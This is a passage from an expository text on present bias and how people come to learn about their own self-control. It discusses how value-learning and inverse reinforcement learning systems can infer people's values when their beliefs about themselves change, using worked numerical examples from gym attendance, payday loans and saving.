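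Heidhues and colleagues see the same ambiguity in the Munich experiment, where participants learned to predict how much dull work they would do. They say the experiment gives strong evidence that participants learned how tiresome the work was, but weaker evidence that they learned about their present bias. Participants may have known about their bias from the start, or they may have misjudged the cost of effort and stayed naive about their bias. But Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain why participants underestimated how much they would change their minds.

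The other possibility is that no one's beliefs about their own bias changed. Borrowers with an especially low β may find that payday loans make their lives worse and stop taking them out. The remaining borrowers would then have a higher average β, even though nobody had become more patient or learned their own β. David Laibson has called this kind of outcome a "model-free equilibrium", because people learn which choices turn out badly without learning why.

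The study cannot rule this out because it surveyed each borrower only once and compared different people. Its measure of experience is also rough, since someone who had borrowed for years, but not recently or not from this lender, would count as inexperienced. People who borrow in almost every pay period may also find it easy to predict that they will borrow again, even if they know little about themselves.

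Allcott and colleagues point out that selection could also work the other way. In their model, sophisticated people borrow again less often, all else equal, so they should be rarer among those with many recent loans. If so, the comparison understates the effect of learning. Which kind of selection is stronger depends on how often people with a low β give up payday loans altogether.

The misattribution account predicts that borrowing should increase with experience, as the student's hours did, whereas sophistication should reduce it somewhat. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, a borrower with a β of 0.74 borrows again 85 per cent of the time if she is fully naive and 76 per cent if she is sophisticated. In the survey, experienced borrowers were more accurate mostly because they forecast more borrowing, rather than because they borrowed less, which suggests little of the increase that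 misattribution predicts. But people who need money more often also take out more loans, so comparing experienced borrowers with less experienced ones cannot settle which account is right.

### Why adults are still naive about new tasks

Someone who knows her β should be able to apply that knowledge when she starts something new, yet most studies of unfamiliar choices find that adults are naive. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that behaviour in unfamiliar settings is a better guide to naivety, because people may only appear sophisticated in familiar ones.

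Familiar and unfamiliar settings do not divide as neatly as this suggests. Some of the studies they cite as evidence of naivety are on gym attendance, quitting smoking and paying off credit cards, with which many participants must have had long experience. Allcott and colleagues instead stress the stakes and the feedback, because payday borrowers can lose a lot of money and can easily see that they have borrowed again. This explanation fits the gym evidence better, but it leaves open whether a borrower who has learned from such feedback knows anything useful about her diet.

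Fedyk provides the clearest evidence of naivety in a new task. Her participants acted with a β of 0.82 but predicted 0.87 for others and 1.03 for themselves, so they foresaw about 70 per cent of other people's present bias and none of their own. Inexperience with the task cannot fully explain their naivety, because they realised that the task would tempt others to put off work.

Part of this difference may come from people misjudging their situation rather than their β. Fedyk found that it was related to participants' optimism that they would enjoy the task more and have more time than others.

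Participants showed more self-awareness in a three-day online experiment run in November 2021 and May 2022. They decided how many strings of characters to transcribe that day or on a later day, at several rates of pay, and predicted some of their later choices. They took on 14 per cent more tasks when the work was for a later day, and they expected a difference about three quarters as large. Depending on the estimation method, their β for work was between 0.70 and 0.79 and their β̂ between 0.80 and 0.88. By these estimates, they foresaw roughly 60 per cent of their present bias.

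The estimates are too imprecise to establish that people brought some self-knowledge with them, as they must have if they could foresee that much in a task that was new to them. The researchers analysed 80 of the 138 people who started, after excluding those whose choices were most inconsistent, and could not statistically distinguish β̂ from β. In the estimates that treat work and money separately, they could not rule out full naivety either. Participants also made their predictions just after doing some of the work, and only a day or two ahead, which may have made forecasting easier.

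### Does present bias itself change with the task?

Failing to transfer a lesson to a new situation is a mistake only if the lesson applies there. The online experiment was designed to measure impatience about work and about money separately. The researchers paid for all the work on the third day, so pay was immediate for choices made that day and delayed for choices made earlier. They found no clear present bias about money, with estimates of β between 0.95 and 1.09.

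Fedyk, like Augenblick and Rabin, had to assume that β is the same for money and work. Under the same assumption, the online experiment's estimates were 0.71 for β and 0.74 for β̂, which would make its participants look almost fully sophisticated. The assumption therefore exaggerates self-awareness in these data. If it has the same effect in Fedyk's data, it cannot explain why her participants seemed so naive.

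A person whose β differs between activities can look naive even if she applies everything she has learned about her bias to a new activity. Suppose a borrower has learned that her β for loans is 0.86, and then starts a dull job for which it is 0.75. If she assumes the two are the same, she will expect to do more work than she does. Her β̂ for the job would be 0.86, which is typical of the people in the online experiment.

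Heidhues and colleagues reply that variation of this kind should not make people wrong on average. Someone whose β differs across situations could learn its average. She would be too optimistic about some new activities and too pessimistic about others, but studies mostly find people too optimistic.

The reply depends on studies sampling activities fairly. Researchers who want to study present bias choose activities that people tend to put off, such as exercise and boring work. If a woman's β averages 0.9 across her daily life but only 0.8 in the chosen activities, she will keep looking too optimistic in studies even though her view of herself is right on average. This could explain partial naivety, but it explains Fedyk's results poorly, because a person who had learned an average of 0.9 would not expect a β of 1.03 for herself and 0.87 for everyone else in the same task.

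A person's present bias may also differ between activities but still be related across them. In the online experiment, participants who were more present-biased about work also tended to be more present-biased about money, with a rank correlation of 0.75. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Their beliefs about the two biases were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.37. One would expect this if people fail to use what they know about one activity to predict another. But the researchers estimated both biases from the same small set of choices, so shared errors could have inflated the first correlation, and they had only half as many predictions as choices from which to estimate beliefs.

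People who fail to apply what they learned in one situation to another do not necessarily misread their motives. They may have learned only to predict one habit, or, as O'Donoghue and Rabin suspected, they may have a correct general view of themselves but fail to apply it to a new case. The Munich participants did apply a lesson from one job to another, but the two jobs were very similar.

### Following the same people into a new task

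To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow people from their first days in an activity, change an incentive once their forecasts had become accurate, and then give them a different activity. New data-entry workers would suit this study because they make a similar choice every day and can see their output. Every week, they would forecast how much work they would do, say how much they would like to do if they could commit to it, and put a value on a bonus for doing more.

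The party example shows what each explanation predicts:

| | He learns his β | He learns the wrong lesson | He always knew his β and learns only about parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he would pay per hour to leave earlier | rises from 1 to 3 | stays at 1 | stays at 3 |
| Expected cut in hours when the harm rises from 10 to 12 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Actual cut at first | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| β̂ at the start of a new activity | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

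Someone who learned his β for parties but did not apply it to other activities would match the first column until the activity changed, then start again with a β̂ of 0.9. To avoid mistaking departures for learning, researchers should compare each worker's answers with her own earlier ones and keep questioning workers who quit.

The change in incentive should be a pay rise that workers receive some weeks after the work, so that it increases the delayed benefit of working. Researchers would announce the rise a week ahead, ask workers how much more they would do, and remind them of it on the day. If workers then did less extra work than they predicted, it would not be because they had forgotten the offer, as the payday borrowers may have. The rise should also be rare, because workers who saw it often could learn to predict its effect without learning anything about β.

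In the last stage, researchers would randomly assign half the workers to an activity unlike data entry, such as an exercise programme. Newcomers who had never done the data-entry job would join them, and everyone would try the activity before making forecasts. Forecasts alone would still reflect mistakes about how hard the activity is, so researchers should estimate β̂ from what people would pay for an incentive. If the experienced workers had learned something general about themselves, their β̂ should start closer to their β than the newcomers' β̂ does to theirs.

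Researchers would also have to estimate each person's β in the new activity, by comparing how much she does on the day with how much she wanted beforehand to do. Suppose her β is 0.7 for data entry and 0.85 for exercise. If she has learned her β for data entry and assumes it also applies to exercise, she will be too pessimistic about exercise. A colleague with the two values reversed will be too optimistic about it. Workers who had only learned to explain away their behaviour would tend to be too optimistic in both activities.

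## When a value learner can hold these beliefs fixed

A value learner usually has to work from everyday choices, without forecasts or experiments like these. It starts with a model of how a person's values, beliefs and biases produce her behaviour, then works backwards to the values that best explain what she did. Economists call this estimating a dynamic discrete choice model, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently arrived at very similar mathematics. The methods now work on a large scale, and Google has used them to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

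Most of these models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, so they include neither β nor β̂. A system that allows for present bias needs a value of β̂ for each person, and the simplest approach is to choose one and never change it.

### Naive or sophisticated throughout

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an early model of this kind. The model was motivated by cases such as someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system that assumes people mostly choose what is best for them would conclude that this person wants to smoke.

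Their model describes a person by her values U, her beliefs about the world, how steeply she discounts (k), how consistently she picks the best option (α) and her type. The type has three possible settings: she does not discount at all, or she discounts and is either naive or sophisticated. She chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(α × EU), where

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

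Here d is the delay before the action, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The two discounting types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person expects to choose as if still looking ahead from today, at delay d + 1. A sophisticated person knows that she will choose at delay 0 when the time comes, as everyone in the model does.

The system multiplies the probabilities of all her choices to get the likelihood of her behaviour under one combination of values, beliefs and type. It then multiplies this likelihood by how plausible the combination was beforehand, repeats the calculation for every other combination, and compares the results.

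In one of their examples, a woman looks for lunch in a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Suppose a doughnut brings 8 units of pleasure at once and 6 units of regret a step later, while the café brings 4 at once and 8 a step later. With k = 1, her options are worth:

| | Seen from the start | Seen from the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop (2 steps away) | 8/3 − 6/4 = 1.17 | |
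| Second doughnut shop (3 steps) | 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.80 | 8 − 6/2 = 5.00 |
| Café, past the second shop (5 steps) | 4/6 + 8/7 = 1.81 | 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.33 |
| Café, by a detour (7 steps) | 4/8 + 8/9 = 1.39 | |

If she is naive, she sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating a doughnut at the second shop. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and takes the detour.

Suppose the system knows everything except the café's later benefit. If a naive woman gives in at the second shop, the system can infer that the benefit is above 3.5, or she would have gone to the nearer shop. It must also be below 14.7, or she would have walked past. If a sophisticated woman takes the detour, the benefit must be between 6 and 14.7. A system whose model had no present bias could explain the trip to the second shop only as a mistake, since someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer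 one.

Evans and colleagues also gave their model three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and once took the detour to the café. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought she prefers the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support for the model, because the participants' answers are consistent with an even split. The comparison also tests the model against other people's guesses, not against what anyone actually wanted.

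Assuming a fixed type causes problems if she learns about her own present bias. Suppose she gives in at the second shop every day for a month and then starts taking the detour. A café benefit of 8 explains both habits if she was naive at first and later became sophisticated. But the model allows only one type for the whole period, so it must either treat one of the habits as a long run of mistakes or infer different values that make both habits less surprising.

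### When the belief does not affect the choice

The woman with a β of 0.7 stays at home on the day of a gym session whatever her β̂, because β̂ matters only when her best choice now depends on what she will do later. A system can ignore β̂ when interpreting choices that don't depend on later ones, such as whether to do a task on the last day before a deadline.

Buying a gym membership is different, because it is worthwhile only if she goes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example in which buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and its benefits are worth 30. Values t steps away are multiplied by 1/(1 + t). Before she buys, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person therefore buys the membership but goes home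 without exercising, while a sophisticated person never buys it. A system that assumed the buyer was sophisticated would have to infer that she enjoyed owning a membership.

Saving also depends on later choices, since a saver has to consider how her future self will spend the money. Yet β̂ can still make no difference. Suppose someone has 24 units of wealth to spend over three years, earns no interest and has β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Her enjoyment of each year is the logarithm of what she spends. She spends c this year and expects to spend a share m of the remainder next year, so she chooses c to maximise

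ln c + 0.7 ln[m(24 − c)] + 0.7 ln[(1 − m)(24 − c)]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so m only adds a constant and doesn't affect the best c, which is 24/(1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 10. She expects to split the remaining 14 evenly between the two later years if she is naive, or to spend 59 per cent of it next year if she is sophisticated. In both cases she spends 10 now, 8.2 next year and 5.8 in the last year.

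Robert Pollak proved this equivalence in 1968. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) extended the comparison to other attitudes to uneven spending, represented by σ in Ali's savings formula. Logarithmic enjoyment corresponds to σ = 1. Whatever the pattern of discounting, sophisticated people save more than naive ones if σ is above 1 and less if it is below 1. Someone who expects to divide her savings badly expects to get less out of each unit she saves, which is a reason to save less. She also expects to be worse off later, which is a reason to save more. These effects cancel at σ = 1.

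By their formulas, a person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 who has to make her wealth last eleven years would spend these shares of it in the first year:

| σ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 10.6% |

A system that has data only on how much people save can therefore fix β̂ at either extreme without much harm if σ is 1 or somewhat higher. But σ is one of the person's values, so the system may have to infer it from the same data.

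Groneck and colleagues also show that the equivalence fails when wages are uncertain or people cannot borrow freely. The share that someone will spend next year then depends on how much she has left, so a sophisticated saver can influence her future self by leaving more or less. The equivalence also covers only how much people save, not where they put it. If a bank offered a locked account at the ordinary interest rate, a sophisticated saver might want it, while a fully naive one would see no reason to use it.

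### When there is little time to learn

Where β̂ does affect choices, a system can still hold it fixed if β̂ changes little during the period observed. How much change is acceptable depends on the choice. Suppose a system estimates how much harm parties do to the student from what he would pay per hour to leave slightly earlier. While his β̂ is 0.9, he would pay 1 per hour. The system divides this by 1 − β̂, or 0.1, and correctly infers that each hour does 10 units of harm.

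If his β̂ then falls to 0.85, he will pay 1.5, and a system that still divides by 0.1 will estimate the harm of each hour at 15 units. If he learns his true β of 0.7, he will pay 3, and the estimate will rise to 30, even though neither parties nor their effect on him has changed. The same fall from 0.9 to 0.85 would raise his forecast of how long he would stay at his first party only from 3 hours to 3.5, and would not change how long he stayed. A system that relies on what people pay for commitments and incentives therefore needs a much more up-to-date β̂ than one that relies on what they do on the day.

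The number of weeks someone has had to learn is a poor guide to how far β̂ has moved. Participants in Munich changed their forecasts substantially after one session of dull work, but phone users surveyed four times over about nine weeks still underestimated their use in the last survey. A fixed β̂ would be a reasonable approximation for those phone users, but a risky one for someone in her first week of a job where she can easily see that she has missed her own targets.

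### When beliefs have settled

After long experience in a stable setting, a person's β̂ may have stopped changing. A system can then use a single value, but it has to estimate that value rather than assume it equals β. In Sial and colleagues' study, the long-standing gym members with more biased memories had a β of 0.55 but a β̂ of 0.89. A system that assumed they were sophisticated would divide what they would pay for an extra visit by 0.45 instead of 0.11, and so underestimate the value they place on a visit by a factor of about four.

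An accurate β̂ is not enough if the person has settled on a false view of the activity. A system that knew the student's β̂ but accepted his inflated opinion of parties would encourage him to stay too long, even though it predicted his hours perfectly.

The setting also has to stay the same. If a system estimates β̂ in one settled part of someone's life, that estimate is only a first guess for the other parts.

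### Why the values remain ambiguous

Even if a system knows a person's β̂ and exactly how she discounts, her choices may not reveal what she values. The gym example shows why. Both women below are naive and give anything t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). The first has the values that Skalse and Abate chose, and we chose the second's values so that she behaves the same way.

| | First woman | Second woman |
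|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 1 |
| Worth of buying, seen from the start | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Worth of exercising, seen at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 |
| Worth of exercising, with no discounting | 14 | −0.5 |

Both women buy a gym membership and then go home without exercising. The first bought it because she expected to exercise, while the second never planned to and likes being a member. At the moment of choice, the first woman values each option exactly as much as the second does, so they would behave alike even if they sometimes chose at random. But the first woman would be much better off exercising, and the second is right to go home. A system designed to help people overcome present bias could not identify from their behavior which of the two needed help.

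Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In nearly every environment of the kind they study, for any set of values there is another that leads to the same behaviour under the person's own discounting but different behaviour under another kind of discounting. This holds for both naive and sophisticated people, even with unlimited data. It matters because a system must combine the person's values with a different discount function to work out what they would do without present bias.

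The theorem proves that a rival explanation exists, not that it is likely. Most people would doubt that anyone enjoys owning a gym card that much, and a system could rule out the second woman's values if it had information about how tiring exercise is. Evans and colleagues add this kind of information by limiting the range of values in their model before it processes any choices, so their conclusions depend partly on those limits.

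Some questions have the same answer under every explanation, though whether a person should exercise more is not one of them. If the membership cost half a unit more, buying would be worth 0.5 to each woman, so a system could predict the effect of the price rise without knowing which woman it was dealing with. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the general point that a quantity can be identifiable even if the values are not, as long as it is the same for all the values that fit the choices.

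Usually the system does not know β either. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume that people are sophisticated, so β̂ always equals β. They prove that even then, every combination of β and δ fits the choices perfectly with some set of values. To narrow the possibilities, a researcher needs circumstances that change the future consequences of a choice without changing how it feels now. Two such circumstances usually identify β and δ in principle, but in the paper's simulations only the product βδ could be estimated precisely. A β of 0.7 with a δ of 1 gives tomorrow about the same weight as a β of 0.74 with a δ of 0.95, so only consequences further ahead can distinguish the two pairs.

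Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for people who change their minds as a reward gets closer, or who are willing to restrict their own future choices. Willingness to restrict choices needs careful interpretation, because many gym members accepted both contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often.

### What delay reveals

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that putting things off until the last minute reveals nothing about β on its own. Suppose someone has two days to pay a parking fine, and the hassle of paying varies randomly from day to day. Over many fines, she pays on the first day 35 per cent of the time. If the hassle is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, it averages 5. A person with a β of 0.7 then pays on the first day when the hassle is below 3.5, which happens 35 per cent of the time.

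But a person with no present bias would do the same if the hassle were 2 on 35 per cent of days and 6 on the rest. The average hassle would then be 4.6, so she would pay when the hassle is 2 and wait when it is 6. Knowing β̂ would not help tell the two people apart, because neither has a choice on the second day.

With longer deadlines, β̂ can affect when people act, but the ambiguity remains. Heidhues and Strack assume that the hassle or benefit of the task follows the same unknown distribution every day, and that a researcher knows the exact chance that a person finishes on each day if she hasn't already. Whatever her β and β̂, that chance never falls as the deadline approaches. They prove that any pattern of chances that never falls is consistent with every β, both for sophisticated people and for fully naive ones. Their proof does not cover partial naivety, though they see no economic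 reason for it to differ.

In practice, researchers estimate β by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution. Heidhues and Strack considered a person with no present bias who has five days to finish a task, and a researcher who knows the true mean and variance of the daily payoffs but not the shape of their distribution. The researcher's estimate of β ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 depending on the assumed shape, although the true value was 1. Assuming that the person was naive rather than sophisticated changed the estimate by less than 0.01, so in this example the error came from the assumed shape, and the choice of a fixed β̂ hardly mattered.

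It helps to know what the person would pay each day to keep the task open rather than have it removed. The value of waiting falls quickly as the deadline approaches if she is waiting for an easier day, and more slowly if she is present-biased. In an example with a sophisticated person and a known δ of 1, Heidhues and Strack found that five days of these payments revealed almost nothing about β, but twenty days were enough to determine it closely.

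Even that result requires the researcher to see one person face the same task repeatedly, or a large group of identical people face it once. No such group exists, and someone who keeps repeating a task has many chances to learn about herself. The more choices a system collects from one person to work out her values, the less safely it can assume that her β̂ stayed the same while she made them. Yet Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that previous methods, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's way of choosing never changes.

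## How a value learner can model beliefs that change

A value learner can also treat β̂ as a hidden quantity that moves while the person's values and her β stay the same. The model then has three parts:

- forecastₜ = F(v, β̂ₜ)
- choiceₜ = A(v, β, β̂ₜ)
- β̂ₜ₊₁ = g(β̂ₜ, eₜ)

Here v stands for her values, eₜ for what she noticed about herself in month t, and g for the rule that updates her belief from this evidence. The system observes her forecasts and choices but never β̂. It looks for the values, β, starting β̂ and update rule that together make her whole record most likely. The fixed types that Evans and colleagues used are the special case in which g always leaves β̂ unchanged.

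No study has tested this model on people. The numbers below are a worked example. The closest research uses simulated people or people learning about something other than themselves.

### A gym-goer whose forecasts fall

Suppose a woman could go to the gym on 20 days a month. The effort of going costs her between $0 and $16, with every amount equally likely, and she finds out the day's cost that morning. Each visit brings a delayed benefit worth $12. With β = 0.6, she goes whenever the cost is below 0.6 × 12 = $7.20. That happens on 45 per cent of days, so she goes 9 times a month.

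She expects to go whenever the cost is below 12β̂, so she forecasts 20 × 12β̂/16 = 15β̂ visits, which is 13.5 when β̂ = 0.9. Some months later her β̂ has fallen to 0.7 and she forecasts 10.5. She still goes 9 times, since β̂ does not affect these choices.

A system that keeps β̂ at 0.9 has to explain the lower forecast in some other way. It solves 20 × 0.9b/16 = 10.5 and infers that the benefit b has dropped to $9.33. Since she still goes whenever the cost is below $7.20, it also infers that β has risen to 7.20/9.33, or 0.77. The system therefore wrongly infers that she now cares less about exercise and has become more patient.

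This mistake would affect any advice the system gave. If she counted the benefit in full, she would go whenever the cost was below $12, which is 15 days a month, but the system would estimate 11.7. It would also estimate that present bias costs her $2.84 a month, but the six visits she misses would have been worth $14.40 to her.

The system's own estimates suggest that something is wrong. If the benefit had fallen to $9.33 and her β were still 0.6, she would have gone only 7 times. To explain why she still went 9 times, the system has to estimate that β rose by exactly enough to offset the fall in b. It would be a strange coincidence if that happened month after month, and a falling β̂ alone explains the same record.

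Letting the values change over time does not solve the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that can follow changing values because new observations never lose their influence on its estimates. This would be useful if the woman were losing interest in exercise. But if such an algorithm also held β̂ at 0.9, it would infer a fall in the benefit that had not happened.

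### Four update rules

Each of the four views about learning implies a different g. Someone who knows the costs and benefits and goes x times in a month can infer that her β is x/15. If experience corrects her, she moves part of the way towards that figure each month:

β̂ₜ₊₁ = β̂ₜ + λ(xₜ/15 − β̂ₜ)

The number λ is the share of the gap that she closes. This is a simple stand-in for Bayes' rule, under which λ would shrink as she became more certain of her belief. In Ali's model, λ would be zero in any month when she was fully committed.

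If she puts off learning, β̂ stays constant until she investigates, then jumps to β. The system has to estimate how likely she is to investigate in any month.

If her memory is selective, she follows the same rule as the woman whom experience corrects, except that x is the number of visits as she remembers it. Suppose she remembers 60 per cent of her visits and 40 per cent of her absences. Nine visits in 20 days then seem like 11, and her β̂ moves toward 0.73 instead of 0.6.

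If she learns the wrong lesson, β̂ never moves and a different belief does. She comes to think that each visit involves an extra hassle, h, and forecasts 20(12β̂ − h)/16 visits. With β̂ = 0.9, she needs a hassle of $3.60 to make sense of going only 9 times, so

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + λ(3.60 − hₜ)

The table shows the forecasts that each rule produces if λ is one third and she goes exactly 9 times every month.

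| Month | Experience corrects her | She puts off learning | Her memory is selective | She blames the hassle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 2nd | 12.0 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| 3rd | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| 4th | 10.3 | 13.5 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Long run | 9.0 | 13.5, or 9.0 if she investigates | 11.0 | 9.0 |

The woman who learns her β and the woman who blames the hassle make the same forecast every month, so a system can't tell them apart from their forecasts, however many it collects. Selective memory is easier to recognise, but four months of forecasts aren't enough. In the fourth month, a woman with selective memory would forecast 11.8 visits, and so would a woman with a perfect memory who closed 15 per cent of the gap each month. It takes many more months to see whether the forecasts stop at 11, which indicates selective memory, or keep falling.

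### Two women who both forecast nine visits

Suppose two women have reached the long run, so both forecast 9 visits and make 9. One has learned from experience and corrected her β̂ to 0.6. The other still has a β̂ of 0.9 and believes in the $3.60 hassle. For simplicity, this belief does not change her behaviour, though in the model of Heidhues and colleagues it would make her go less often.

If each visit now brings a further $2 of delayed benefit, a woman expects to make 20 × 2β̂/16 more visits. The one who has learned her β forecasts 1.5 more, and the one who blames the hassle forecasts 2.25 more. Both actually make 1.5 more. A system that had kept β̂ fixed at 0.9 would by now have estimated the benefit at $8 and β at 0.9 for both women, concluded that neither was naive, and predicted 2.25 extra visits from each.

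In practice, an extra benefit of $2 is too small to tell the two women apart, because both would probably say 2 if asked for a whole number. With $8 of extra benefit, they would say 6 and 9, a difference that a system might detect in a single person's answers. The system also has to ask before the new benefit starts, because a woman who has had it for some months will already have adjusted her forecast or found another hassle to blame.

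### What the data must contain

A value learner cannot infer the values from forecasts and attendance alone, even if it has the right update rule, because attendance depends only on β × b and forecasts only on β̂ × b. Suppose the benefit were $14.40 instead of $12, with a β of 0.5 and a starting β̂ of 0.75. The woman would still go 9 times and forecast 13.5 visits. If she closed a third of the gap each month, her later forecasts would match too, so the learner could not tell which benefit was correct even from ten years of records.

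The system can tell the competing explanations apart by comparing rewards that she enjoys at once with rewards that she enjoys later. An immediate reward of $2 adds 2.5 visits and a delayed one adds 1.5, so her β is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Before she has learned anything, she expects the rewards to add 2.5 and 2.25 visits, so her β̂ is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. Once the system knows β, it can divide $7.20 by 0.6 to get the $12 benefit. The immediate reward should be something like a free drink at the gym, not cash.

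The system therefore needs to collect her forecasts at regular intervals and record her attendance. It also needs to change both kinds of reward occasionally, with a forecast of how she will respond to each change. It has to repeat the changes because a single test gives β̂ only for that month. To recognise selective memory, it should also ask how often she remembers going. Asking her to rate the effort on the day would help show whether the hassle is real.

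Few people would answer so many questions, and a designer with less data will be tempted to compensate with a more flexible model. If β̂ can take any value each month, the system has to fit twelve unknown beliefs to twelve forecasts. It can then reproduce any series perfectly, including one in which the woman's values really had changed. An update rule reduces the twelve unknowns to two, the starting β̂ and λ, but the system's conclusions then depend on the rule being right.

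Combining the rules makes forecasts ambiguous again. A forecast of 10.5 visits fits a β̂ of 0.7 with no imagined hassle, a β̂ of 0.8 with a hassle of $1.20, or a β̂ of 0.9 with a hassle of $2.40. Combining them also makes computation harder. Rawat and Rust explain that the number of situations a standard method must consider grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities it tracks. Tracking two extra beliefs with 100 possible values each would multiply that number by 10,000.

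A sensible compromise is to assume that people share some features, such as λ, and estimate those from many people at once. The system can consider several update rules and judge them by how well they predict something they were not fitted to, such as the response to a new reward. If a rule gets that response wrong, a slightly better fit to twelve past forecasts is little reason to prefer it.

### Inferring values from people who are still learning

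Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which a person is still finding out what she likes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) modeled a person choosing among slot machines whose payouts she doesn't know. An assistant sees which machine she picks, but not what she wins, and can pull a different one on her behalf. They simulated people with five ways of learning, each playing four machines for 50 rounds.

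Some assistants assumed that the person already knew the best machine and only made occasional mistakes. After five choices, these assistants' estimates of the payouts were worse than estimates made with no information for three of the five kinds of learner. For four of the five, these assistants did more harm than good.

A system that allows for learning can still do harm if it assumes the wrong learning rule. One simulated person usually chose the machine that had paid best so far and sometimes chose at random. An assistant with the right model of her raised her winnings by 2.13 on average. Another assumed she chose each machine in proportion to how likely she thought it was to be the best, and lowered her winnings by 2.18. The assistant that ignored learning lowered them by 3.95. If this carries over to self-control, a system that mistakes one of the four views for another could do worse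 than one that does not intervene.

Chan and colleagues also found that the people who learn best on their own are not always the easiest to help. Someone who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone, but the assistant can infer every payout from these choices and then play almost as well as an expert. Similarly, a gym-goer who overreacts to each bad month may be easier for a system to model than one who revises her view of herself slowly and sensibly.

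Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, used the learning itself as evidence. If a learner keeps improving by its own standards, the direction in which its behaviour changes shows what those standards are. Suppose the learner chooses action a in situation s with probability π₂(a|s) after an improvement. They proved that, for a certain kind of learner, an observer can recover the reward as

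r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ × the average of D(s′)

where α measures how randomly the learner chooses, γ is its discount factor, and D(s′) measures how much its way of choosing has changed in the situation that comes next. The recovered reward may differ from the true one, but it leads to the same best behaviour. In a test on a small grid, the learner scored −19.7 before one improvement and 0.72 after it. Software trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

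Jacq and colleagues tested only software, and their central assumption, that behavior improves with learning, often fails for present-biased people. The gym-goer's attendance stays at 9 visits as she learns. The student who misread himself went from 5 hours at each party to 7, and an observer who took this for improvement would wrongly conclude that long parties suit him.

Later methods assume more about how the learner learns. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees successive snapshots of how the learner chooses and looks for the reward that explains the change from each to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's actions and the situations it took them in, but assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. For the gym-goer, this would mean knowing λ. If her forecast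 drops from 13.5 to 12 in a month, it is heading toward 9 if λ is one third, but toward 10.5 if λ is one half.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how much an observer can learn about a person's preferences without knowing how that person learns them. If the observer knows only that serious mistakes become rare, it can work out which option the person likes best but not how much she likes the others. Someone who always picks the same film might dislike the rest or enjoy them just as much. The observer can learn more if the person sometimes picks other options, choosing each more often the more she expects to like it. If her estimates of her own tastes also approach the truth, the observer's average error shrinks as it sees more choices.

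Those mathematical guarantees hold only for people whose beliefs about themselves end up correct. A woman with a selective memory settles on a false belief about herself, and so does a woman who blames the hassle. In either case, more observations would make a system more confident in its mistake.

The closest precedent for a moving β̂ comes from robotics. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) treated a person's understanding of a robot as a hidden state and trained a neural network as its update rule. They fitted the network to 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm with finger gestures. The arm tended to drift to one side, which participants had to discover. A second group of 10 people gave better commands when the robot taught them about the drift by exaggerating it at first.

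This has the same structure as the gym model and involves real people, but those people were learning about a machine. Tian and colleagues also inferred people's beliefs from their actions alone, assuming that people do roughly what is best given what they believe. That assumption does not hold for present-biased people. Actions alone would also not be enough to infer their beliefs, since the gym-goer makes 9 visits whether her β̂ is 0.9 or 0.6.

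### From a naive plan to a sophisticated one in rounds

A person might also learn to predict her own behavior without forming any belief about her β. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) describe such a procedure for tasks that a person does once, at a time she chooses. In each round, she expects to behave as she did in the previous round and chooses the best response to that expectation.

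The earlier chore, with an effort of 6 and a benefit of 1 a day, now has a deadline nine days away. With β = 0.7, putting it off saves her 1.8 but loses her 0.7 a day, so she will accept a delay of one or two days but not three.

| Round | Days on which she would do the chore if she had not done it yet | Day she does it |
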